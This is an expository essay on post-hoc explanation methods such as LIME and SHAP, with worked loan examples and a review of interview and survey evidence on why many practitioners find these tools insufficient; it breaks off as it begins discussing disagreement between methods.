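# Why many practitioners find AI explanation tools insufficient for their goals

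## What explanation tools compute and what people want from them

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 language-processing experts for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, and 11 said that the tools they use to explain their models were not sufficient for their goals. A tool can help someone a good deal without being sufficient for their goal.

The tools come from explainable AI, a field that developed because machine-learning models can be hard to interpret. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples. Given the details of a loan application, for instance, it returns a probability that the borrower will default. In the most accurate models, that function often involves thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell from them why one applicant scored high and another low. Yet practitioners, the people who build,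 validate or deploy such models, have to find the models' faults, defend their outputs and tell other people how they behave.

One way around the difficulty is to use an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that people can read its decision logic directly, such as a short decision tree or a table of points. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, prefer such models where they are feasible, but nobody yet knows how to build a large language model in that form. Claims that a model is inherently interpretable also need checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word, which some researchers took for a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt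 on the idea.

The other way is to keep the complex model and explain it afterwards. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Most popular methods are local, meaning they explain one prediction at a time, and most produce feature attributions, which score each input feature's contribution to that prediction.

### From one prediction to a list of scores

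Take an invented lender whose model looks at only two features, the applicant's debt and the length of the applicant's credit history. As reference values the lender picks low debt and a long history. The model gives these default risks:

| | Long history (reference) | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt (reference) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High debt | 0.20 | 0.60 |

An applicant with high debt and a short history gets 0.60, which is 0.50 above the reference. The lender refuses anyone above 0.25, so this applicant gets no loan. In this model, a short history has no effect by itself but adds 0.40 when debt is high. Interactions like this make it awkward to give each feature a single score, because neither feature produces the 0.40 alone.

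Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It rests on the idea that even a very crooked function may look nearly straight over a small enough stretch. The method runs as follows:

1. Describe the input by parts that a person would recognise and that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. For the loan, the parts are high debt and short history.
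2. Perturb the input: make many altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts switched off.
3. Query the complex model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that near copies count for more.
5. Fit a linear model, a plain weighted sum of the parts, to those outputs, and report its weights as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

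$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the complex model, $z$ runs over the altered copies, $\pi_x(z)$ measures how close a copy is to the original input $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use the penalty to cap the number of words in the explanation. The procedure doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it works on any classifier.

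If all four combinations in the loan table count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum gives high debt a score of 0.30 and short history 0.20. It estimates the applicant's risk at 0.50, while the model's output is 0.60, because a plain sum can't reproduce the interaction. If a combination's weight is instead halved for each feature on which it differs from the applicant, the estimate improves to 0.56 and the scores become 0.37 and 0.27. Both pairs of scores are correct outputs of the method, and they differ only because the two weightings define closeness to the applicant differently.

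Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that an explanation made of image patches cannot account for a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", since the tone is in every patch. They also noted that if a model curves sharply even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating how well the simple model fits and showing the user that estimate.

SHAP, the main alternative, takes its rule for dividing up a prediction from game theory, where Shapley values settle how players who earned something jointly should share it. In Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the players are the features and the thing to share is the gap between the prediction and a base value. Start from the base, switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how much the output moves at each step. The movement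 depends on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

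The loan has two orders:

- Debt first: the risk goes from 0.10 to 0.20, and history then takes it to 0.60. Debt gets 0.10 and history gets 0.40.
- History first: the risk stays at 0.10, and debt then takes it to 0.60. History gets 0 and debt gets 0.50.

The averages are 0.30 for debt and 0.20 for history, and they add up to the 0.50 rise. (They match LIME's equal-weight scores because there are only two features. With more, the two methods generally part.)

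Lundberg and Lee require explanations to have three properties. The scores must add up to the prediction, and an absent feature must score zero. The third property, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They proved that among explanations that take the form of a sum, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's creators chose its closeness weights by rule of thumb, and with those weights LIME can violate the first or third property. With different weights, LIME's regression yields Shapley values. A widely used version of SHAP computes them this way because the number of combinations that a direct calculation must evaluate doubles with each added feature.

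The proof leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models cannot run with a blank in the input, so SHAP fills the gap with an average over other data, and it commonly assumes that features are independent to keep the computation manageable. If high debt and short histories tend to occur together in real borrowers, that assumption is false, and the scores are based partly on kinds of applicants the lender rarely sees. The loan example uses a simpler convention, a fixed reference applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses a procedure by Wells Fargo bank researchers that uses the same convention to explain credit denials. A different reference would give different scores for the same applicant and model.

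Gradient methods use calculus instead of altered copies to compute how steeply the model's output rises or falls as each input value changes slightly. They then turn those slopes into scores, one per word for text. Unlike LIME, they require access to the model's internal computations.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the output, and it contains no scores. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. There are two counterfactual explanations for the applicant with high debt and a short history, because low debt alone would have reduced the risk to 0.10 and a long history alone would have reduced it to 0.20, both under the lender's limit.

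### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that learns from human-written explanations to produce a fluent paragraph for each prediction. The paragraph will sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects the computation behind the prediction. They imagine a judge who reads such a paragraph next to a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse for that judge than no explanation.

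Asking people whether an explanation looks good therefore doesn't test whether it is faithful, and neither does checking whether they work better with it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

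*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that plausibility and fidelity can change separately in image classifiers. The researchers planted a shortcut in the training data, a cue that predicts the label there but not elsewhere, and then tried several ways to stop the models from relying on it. Two of these raised plausibility more consistently than fidelity. Another made the models more robust to the shortcut but lowered fidelity. The researchers also caution that high fidelity shows only that an explanation captures the evidence a model uses, not that the model uses the right evidence. For someone looking for a fault in a model, a faithful explanation that looks absurd may be the most valuable kind.

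Whether a score is faithful depends on what the reader takes it to mean. "Debt: 0.30" is accurate as debt's share of the 0.50 rise under Shapley's rule. But it understates how much the risk would drop if the applicant cleared the debt, which is 0.50, and overstates how much high debt would raise the risk for an otherwise ordinary applicant, which is 0.10. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general requirement of faithfulness says a score must match the model's behaviour, but not what claim a reader should take from it, which only the purpose of the explanation can settle. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) splits fidelity into soundness, or truth to the model, and completeness, or enough information to compute the model's output. The loan scores are incomplete, because someone who used them to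 calculate the risk for an applicant with a short history and low debt would get 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, while the model gives 0.10.

An explanation simpler than the model probably can't be strictly faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose that researchers measure faithfulness by degrees and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task, which requires knowing the task.

### What the explanations are for

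The usual list of purposes comes from a 2018 survey of the field by Adadi and Berrada. In Markus and colleagues' summary, people want explanations to justify decisions and comply with the law, to control a system by catching and correcting its mistakes, to improve a model by learning why it produced an output, and to discover something new from the patterns the model has found. Dhaini and colleagues sorted their interviewees' answers by this scheme, and most fell under "justify". Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who could pick several goals. Of these, 58.8% chose understanding patterns in data, the same share chose enhancing trust, and 52.9% chose debugging. Only 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations.

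The category "justify" is too broad. It includes interviewees' answers about both complying with regulations and winning clients' acceptance, and an explanation might do one well and the other badly. "Control" and "improve" are hard to separate in practice, since the person who catches a model's mistake usually wants to fix the model. Splitting the first category and merging the other two gives three practical goals, which are debugging, justification and stakeholder communication.

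Debugging a model means finding that it behaves wrongly, locating the cause and repairing it. An attribution can be very useful at the start of this process. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that one of its predictions relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The scores did not show why the classifier relied on these words or how to repair it lastingly. The reason was in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Deleting the message headers would not have been enough, because the classifier would then have relied on the names of people who posted often. In the loan case, the score of 0.20 for short history likewise does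 not tell a developer whether a short history really does signal risk in indebted borrowers or whether the model learned that from a handful of odd records.

Justification means giving reasons for a decision to someone entitled to judge or contest it. Wachter and colleagues say that a person affected by a decision needs to understand why it was reached, have grounds for contesting it, and know what would have to change to get a better result next time. Members of the public who took part in the study *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) similarly wanted explanations so that they could spot errors, such as wrong data behind a poor credit score, and base an appeal on them.

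A refused applicant who gets the two loan scores might reasonably subtract them from 0.60. Taking off 0.20 for a longer history leaves 0.40, and taking off 0.30 for lower debt leaves 0.30. Both are over the limit of 0.25, so neither step looks worth the effort, even though either one would have secured the loan. The scores are correct Shapley values, but they would still mislead the applicant. A more philosophical worry is that an attribution records what moved a number, whereas a reason, in the sense that matters to a court or a complaints office, is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the common assumption that the tools reveal a model's reasons. Even on a more generous view, somebody still has to explain why high debt is a fair ground for refusal.

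Stakeholder communication means conveying how a model behaves to people who did not build it, so that they can use or oversee it. Their needs differ widely. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) give the example of a hospital, where the physician has to reconcile a model's recommendation with clinical judgement and defend it to the patient, the patient may want to explain it to family, and the nursing staff need to know how it affects treatment. Suresh and colleagues treat what people know separately from what they need, because an auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer without having the same training. They also observe that methods designed without a particular user in mind are often clearest to the people who build them.

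*Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration* gives a medical example in which a highlighted scan shows that a model identified the right tumour type because of a text mark at the edge of the image. A developer can act on that immediately, but the paper suggests that a rule or a sentence in ordinary language often helps domain experts more than a map of relevant pixels.

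If Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is right to follow the psychologist Fritz Heider, people who use explanation tools mostly want a stable picture of the system that lets them predict and control it. Scores for one prediction are a poor basis for that picture. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.20 for "short history" on one file will probably expect a short history to count against the next applicant too, but it will make no difference if that applicant has little debt.

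## What practitioners say, and how far their answers can be trusted

### Eleven dissatisfied experts out of fifteen

Dhaini and colleagues held their 15 interviews over Zoom between December 2023 and September 2024. They looked for people with at least two years' experience of explaining language-processing models. They found candidates through earlier research contacts, referrals and searches on sites such as LinkedIn, and wrote to 94 people. Fourteen showed interest, and one more came through a referral. Two researchers attended each interview, and the interviewees received the questions in advance.

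The headline figure mixes practitioners with academics, because some of the 15 interviewees were university researchers and Dhaini and colleagues give the answers on sufficiency only for the whole group. The paper lists ten interviewees from industry and five from universities, but its discussion of limitations refers to nine practitioners and six people from research institutions. The difference may be due to one of the ten, a data scientist at a start-up research lab.

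Between six and ten of the ten practitioners found their tools insufficient. The low figure assumes that all five academics were among the 11 dissatisfied interviewees, and the high figure that all four satisfied interviewees were academics. If there were nine practitioners, the range is five to nine. On either count, most of the practitioners in the sample were dissatisfied, but that could mean a bare majority or all of them.

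The researchers classed the goals of 13 interviewees at least partly as justification, and those of nine solely as justification. Some of these interviewees wanted explanations for reassurance. A data scientist at a consultancy wanted them "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations" among clients such as doctors, who were afraid to trust models that gave no reasons. Two others wanted explanations partly to debug machine-translation systems, yet the paper lists their goals only under justification. Seven of the 15 interviewees said that explainability had been a main requirement in their projects, five called it an additional feature, and for three it had been neither.

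Every interviewee used SHAP or LIME. Eight named SHAP, seven named LIME, and six also used gradient methods. They mostly applied them to classifiers, for tasks such as detecting hate speech, spotting misinformation or matching CVs to jobs. The figure of 11 in 15 therefore reflects opinions in 2024 of two families of tools, used mainly on text classifiers. Interviewees already found these tools too computationally demanding to run on large language models, and Dhaini and colleagues expected people to rely on them less as such models spread.

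The interviewers asked practitioners whether they believed their methods were sufficient, given their motivation and goals. The paper sorts the replies only into "sufficient" and "not sufficient", so readers can't tell how far short the tools fell. The tools were clearly of some use, since one interviewee, a senior data scientist, recalled that they had helped to show why a model accepted or rejected an insurance claim.

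Dhaini and colleagues also asked what made explanation methods hard to adopt, and here they drew mainly on the people from industry. They sorted the answers into six categories:

- **Concepts.** The field lacks agreed terms, standards and guidelines. An explanation that makes sense to the expert may be unclear to a client, and companies have trouble working out what the EU's AI Act requires of them.
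- **Resources.** The methods need a lot of memory and computation, and the delay can make a system too slow for live use. Large language models make this much worse.
- **Performance.** Models that are explainable by design often predict less accurately. This matters most in medicine and law, where people need both accuracy and explanations.
- **Evaluation.** There is no agreed way to measure how good an explanation is, no benchmark for comparing methods, and little data in which people have marked what the right explanation would be.
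- **Tooling.** Nobody maintains some of the software libraries, so using them takes extra work.
- **Language and domain.** Good explanations are harder to get for text in languages other than English. An engineer without medical training may also be unable to make sense of an explanation of a prediction about a medical text.

These complaints are very different. Someone who thought SHAP's scores were misleading could have answered "not sufficient", but so could someone who was happy with the scores and frustrated by an abandoned software library. Dhaini and colleagues do not connect the 11 answers to particular complaints, so we can't conclude that the explanations themselves were at fault in most of these cases.

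The interviews are better evidence of what problems practitioners have than of how many are dissatisfied. The researchers heard no new themes in the later interviews, which suggests that the list of problems is fairly complete for people like those interviewed. The interviews don't establish how common each problem is, and Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalizing from their percentages. They also point out that their analysis depends on the researchers' judgement, so another team might have sorted the same interviews differently.

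### Helpful is not the same as sufficient

Moshkovitz and colleagues got much more positive answers. They asked people to describe a recent project that involved an explanation method and to say how far the method had helped them achieve their goals. Of the 34 respondents who had used post-hoc methods, 15 (44.1%) said the method had helped significantly, 11 (32.4%) moderately, five slightly and one not at all. The other two chose "not applicable".

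Fifteen of the same people did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Fifteen also found it challenging "to understand or explain the XAI results to end users". This answer combines two problems, since a person can understand a chart but fail to explain it to others. Thirteen had difficulty fitting the methods into their existing work. Eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight expected them to be correct because the explanations matched what they already believed.

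This survey is even less representative of practitioners in industry than the interviews are. About 71% of its 34 respondents worked in academia and only six in industry, so the smaller study by Dhaini and colleagues probably includes more practitioners.

One person could truthfully give both answers. A tool is helpful if its user gets further with it than without it, and sufficient if it gets the user all the way to the goal. The developer who learns from LIME that a classifier relies on the word "Posting" has had significant help, but still has a broken classifier. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for monitoring how well companies can explain their models' decisions, makes the same distinction. It calls SHAP and LIME "genuinely useful" but "not sufficient for governance", because an auditor will want to know what percentage of a system's decisions the company can explain adequately, and whether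 that percentage is rising or falling. Scores for single predictions don't show this. This is an argument for a new framework rather than evidence about what auditors ask, but it shows how a tool that is useful for one goal can be insufficient for another.

The goals also differed. Justification was the main goal in the interviews, while understanding data was among the most common in the survey. People probably find it easier to feel that a tool has helped them understand data, where any new insight counts, than that it has helped them satisfy a client who may keep asking questions. The framing may also have mattered, because survey respondents had to pick one recent project and may well have thought of one that worked, whereas interviewees were judging their methods in general.

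Chance could also account for a good deal. If $x$ of $n$ people give an answer and $\hat p=x/n$, Wilson's formula, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives this range for the true share in the population:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z=1.96$, the range would contain the true share in about 95% of random samples. The results are wide:

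| Answer | People | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools not sufficient (Dhaini and colleagues) | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
| Tools sufficient (Dhaini and colleagues) | 4 of 15 | 27% | 11–52% |
| Helped significantly or moderately (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | 26 of 34 | 76% | 60–88% |
| Helped significantly (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | 15 of 34 | 44% | 29–61% |

With 11 of 15 dissatisfied, the dissatisfied share of the population could plausibly be anywhere from slightly under half to nearly nine in ten. If we treat "helped significantly" as the closest match to "sufficient", the studies' results are 17 percentage points apart, but their intervals overlap from 29% to 52%, so the results may be consistent.

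Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a random sample and neither study had one. Eighty of the 94 experts whom Dhaini and colleagues invited did not accept. They may have been content and had nothing to report, or they may have given up on explanation tools altogether. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been keener to answer their survey. Interviewing or surveying more people in the same way would narrow the intervals but would not remove this problem.

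Moshkovitz and colleagues also heard from nine people who had used only inherently interpretable models. Seven said that these models had helped significantly and two said moderately. This weakly supports the view that the trouble lies in explaining a complex model after the fact. If they and the post-hoc users were equally satisfied, a difference at least this unlikely would arise by chance about 13% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers). The nine were also more experienced. Four had worked in machine learning for over nine years, compared with about a quarter of the post-hoc users, and all had at least three years' experience. People also presumably choose simple models for problems that simple models can handle. Three of the nine still said that they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

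### What larger and later surveys measure

Another kind of dissatisfaction shows in the tools practitioners wish they had. In *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) asked 34 practitioners, 23 through a questionnaire and 11 in interviews, to rate hypothetical tools for preventing problems with transparency, fairness, security or privacy. They gave the highest rating to a tool that could explain a model after it was built.

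Baldassarre and colleagues point out that such tools, including SHAP and LIME, already existed, and suggest that practitioners either found them unsuitable or did not know about them. The paper is inconsistent about how many of the 34 were already using post-hoc explanations. Its summary of findings lists them among the most used strategies, but its discussion describes them as infrequently used. The demand for these tools is clear, but only one of these conflicting statements supports the popular reading that practitioners want them and seldom use them.

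The same study suggests that some of the frustration has little to do with tools. Half of the 34 said that their team had found a problem of this kind and not fixed it. Of the twelve people who answered a follow-up question about the reasons, seven said that a solution would have taken too long and six said that it was likely to reduce the system's performance. None said that their team hadn't known what to do.

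The larger surveys come from financial regulators, who survey firms rather than individuals. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), produced with the Financial Conduct Authority, has answers from 118 firms, 75% of which were using AI. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method, 72% used feature importance, a general ranking of which inputs matter most to a model, and 64% used Shapley methods. Over half used three or more methods.

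Rarely using post-hoc explanations therefore looks unusual, at least in British finance. But use is a poor guide to satisfaction. A firm may run SHAP because its risk department requires it, and a firm with three methods may have added the second and third because the first was not enough, or because a software package included them all.

The regulators asked how well firms understood the AI they used, but not whether the explanation methods were sufficient. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 46% reported only a partial understanding and 34% claimed a complete one. Widespread use of explanation methods evidently does not bring widespread understanding. The main reason the survey gives is that firms understood models bought from other companies less well than their own. Better scores would not remove this limit, since a buyer who can query a model still may not know what data went into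 it.

Reliance on such suppliers has grown since. The regulators' fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, came out in October 2026. AI adoption has risen from 75% of firms to 86% in two years (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). Third-party AI has reached 53% of the systems that matter most to a firm's business (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). If bought-in models are still the ones that firms understand least, the gap in understanding now affects many of their most important systems.

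According to Financial Institutions News' *boe publishes summary of ai roundtables* (2026), some firms told the Bank of England that the traditional emphasis on understanding a model's inner workings is untenable for complex AI. These firms have an obvious interest in lighter requirements. Still, their complaint is more radical than that of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees, who wanted better explanations, because it treats such understanding as unattainable.

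Research on industry since 2023 is somewhat more favorable to the tools. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of studies, found that practitioners had moved from ignoring such toolkits to using them in daily work. They praised the toolkits for saving teams from building everything from scratch. Many now adapt the output of SHAP and LIME to show the features that their clients or managers care about, which suggests that they find these tools useful but not sufficient as supplied. The review also found that practitioners still lack support in using the toolkits effectively and appropriately, so some who are pleased with a tool may be using it incorrectly.

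### Satisfied users who had not understood

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether practitioners understood their tools, which none of these surveys did. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems in their work. Then they built an exercise around six of those problems and watched 11 people from the same kind of job attempt it.

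Each participant got American census records from 1994, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tool for understanding the model. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, an inherently interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature, so people can examine each curve separately. Everyone received a printed tutorial and could explore the data freely before answering questions. Kaur and colleagues scored leniently, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any call for further tests, as finding the problem.

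| Problem | How it came up in the exercise | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employment | 1 |
| Redundant features | Two features with the same information about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped into four crude ranges | 3 |
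| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 |

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems (2.6 if calculated from the counts for each problem). On a scale from 1 to 7, they still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

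The average of 2.5 overstates how well the participants did. Most of them spotted the last two problems, but the questions hinted at those, and a sensible data scientist could have answered without an explanation tool. The other four problems were faults in the data, the kind a tool should reveal. The 11 participants found those faults a total of 11 times, an average of one each.

The age feature shows the problem most clearly. The researchers had changed the age of so many high earners to 38 that the charts showed a sharp peak there. One participant noticed the peak, said "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense", and moved on. The chart accurately showed that the model had learned from the corrupted data that 38-year-olds earn more, but the participant took this as confirmation that the model was right. Another participant ran a separate statistical test on the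 same data, got a result that agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. Several trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

Eleven people are too few to settle much, so Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, randomly divided into four groups. Two groups saw charts from the additive model and two saw charts from SHAP. For each tool, one group saw the real charts and the other saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa.

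The scrambled charts should have looked odd to anyone who thought about them, but they did not significantly change how reasonable people found the explanations, how often they voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness above the middle of the scale. The scrambling did make people less confident that the underlying model was reasonable, as it should have, so they noticed something, but most did not act on it.

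Very few of the people Kaur and colleagues asked could say what the scores on the charts meant. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% described the score correctly and another 16.4% gave a partial description. More than half showed no understanding of it, and often mistook it for the model's prediction or the person's actual income class.

Users in general were too confident, but those who felt surer of their understanding did read the charts more accurately. The correlation was 0.49, so confidence accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

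These results are limited evidence about daily work. Participants were paid about $20 to look at unfamiliar data, and they had less reason to be careful than someone about to launch a product. In the survey, they could not explore the data themselves. No group worked without a tool, so the results cannot show whether having one helped or hindered people. The results do apply to a very common type of model. The SHAP charts explained a model built from gradient-boosted decision trees, which accounted for 32% of AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey.

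In the same study, people read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's, and they were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. Yet the participant who accepted the peak at 38 was using the additive model. An interpretable model can still mislead someone who does not read it critically, so the seven satisfied users in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey could also have been misled.

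A smaller study has since found much the same pattern. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, gave 21 people a model that predicted Californian house prices and asked them to use LIME and SHAP to judge whether it worked as intended. Weber had corrupted the data by replacing the income figures for a quarter of the more expensive homes and by swapping the labels of longitude, one of the most important features, and the number of households, one of the least important. After the swap, the explanations showed latitude as vital and longitude as nearly irrelevant, which makes no sense for a location.

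The participants liked the tools and rated their own understanding highly overall, but only two found a fault using SHAP and only one using LIME. Two-thirds of the 21 were students, so the result is weaker evidence about professionals than Kaur and colleagues' result, and again nobody worked without a tool for comparison. Weber also notes that LIME and SHAP were not designed specifically for debugging. But the example was simple, and a developer with a real product would face faults that are harder to see.

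### What a satisfied or dissatisfied answer is worth

When practitioners say that a tool helped them significantly, their answers show that they felt they got something from it, but not whether what they got was true. Whether this matters depends on the goal. If the goal was to reassure a nervous client and the client was reassured, the practitioner may be right that the tool helped, though a scrambled explanation might have worked as well. In debugging, a false sense of understanding is harmful because it makes people stop looking for the fault, as when the participant accepted the peak at 38 while the fault was on the screen.

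Practitioners' ratings of how well a tool serves a particular goal are no more reliable. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten experts rated how well LIME and SHAP explained a model for detecting costly shortcuts in software design. They gave LIME its highest rating for causality, a full point above SHAP's, even though neither method can establish what causes anything outside the model.

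Some evidence suggests that dissatisfied practitioners understand the tools better than satisfied ones. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were slightly less inclined to find the explanations and the model reasonable. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees were also experienced, so their discontent may reflect a sound knowledge of what SHAP and LIME cannot do.

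But people can also be dissatisfied for bad reasons. One of the 11 participants Kaur and colleagues observed lost faith in SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its scores, and ended up making little use of it. Some people in the larger survey expected the tools to check automatically for social bias in the data, which no such tool could do at the time. Anyone who expected this would correctly call SHAP insufficient for that goal, but would have misunderstood what SHAP is for. More experienced people are not always more sceptical, either. When Weber asked 17 developers and computer science students about LIME and SHAP in a separate survey, opinion split about evenly, and the more experienced respondents saw more benefit in the tools.

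So neither group's overall verdict can be taken at face value. Specific complaints are more useful because other people can check them. The complaint the two groups most clearly share is that they have trouble judging the quality of explanations. It was common among Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees, most of whom were dissatisfied. Most of the 34 post-hoc users in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey were satisfied, but 15 of the 34 also reported this problem. Since 26 of the 34 said their method had helped moderately or significantly, at least seven must have said this while also reporting trouble judging the quality of explanations.

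## Choosing a method and checking its output

Many of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed could not check the quality of an explanation, mainly because they had nothing to check it against. A lender can test a prediction by waiting to see whether the borrower defaults, but no later event shows how much the borrower's debt contributed to that prediction, and anyone who already knew would not need the tool. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that measures of explanation quality can therefore usually rank methods against each other but rarely show how good any of them is.

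Users still have to pick a method, and the number of methods keeps growing. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It labeled 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. Respondents to their survey named 16 feature-attribution techniques. Asked why they had chosen a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it.

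### Settings that change the scores

Practitioners who choose SHAP or LIME still have to choose its settings, which affect the result. In SHAP, the important setting is the reference, also called the baseline or background data, which supplies values for absent features.

The lender in the earlier example compared its applicant with someone who had low debt and a long credit history. Suppose it uses its existing customers instead, all of whom have long histories and half of whom have high debt. Against the low-debt customers, the scores stay as they were. Against the high-debt customers, debt scores zero, because the applicant has the same debt as they do, and history gets the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.60. SHAP averages the two:

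| Applicant compared with | Debt | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, long history | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| High debt, long history | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Customers, half of each kind | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Every row has the same model, applicant and refusal, but the main reason for the refusal changes from debt to history.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that the choice of zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attributions. Even a user who settles on "our customers" as the reference will normally draw a sample of them, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs with different samples can produce different explanations of the same prediction. *RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full dataset has a negligible effect as long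 as the two have similar distributions, and that the real danger is skewed or manipulated reference data. That argument is reassuring about two samples from one population, but it doesn't help the lender decide between an ideal borrower and an average customer.

LIME's equivalent is the width of the neighbourhood, which sets how quickly altered copies lose weight as they get further from the original input. Take another invented model, which predicts default from age alone:

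| Age | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

For a borrower of 45, a straight line fitted to the ages from 35 to 55 rises by 0.05 per decade. A line fitted to all five ages falls by 0.04 per decade. So age counts against this borrower in the narrow neighbourhood and in the borrower's favour in the wide one. (LIME reduces the weights gradually instead of cutting off at a fixed age, but the effect is the same.)

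*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that in the real tool, too, the sign of a score can change with the width, even for features with scores large enough that a user would look at them. Gaudel et al. (2022) observe in *s-LIME* that the version of LIME for tables sets the width at 0.75 without explanation. When they reduced it to 0.1 on a wine dataset, every score became zero. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose the width, but *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) finds no widely accepted criterion, and *Green LIME* (2025) describes the question as still under discussion. Among Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents, 26.5% said that unclear parameter choices had been a problem.

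### When two methods disagree

Someone unsure about one method might run a second. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used tools such as LIME and SHAP every day. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction, which is known as the disagreement problem.

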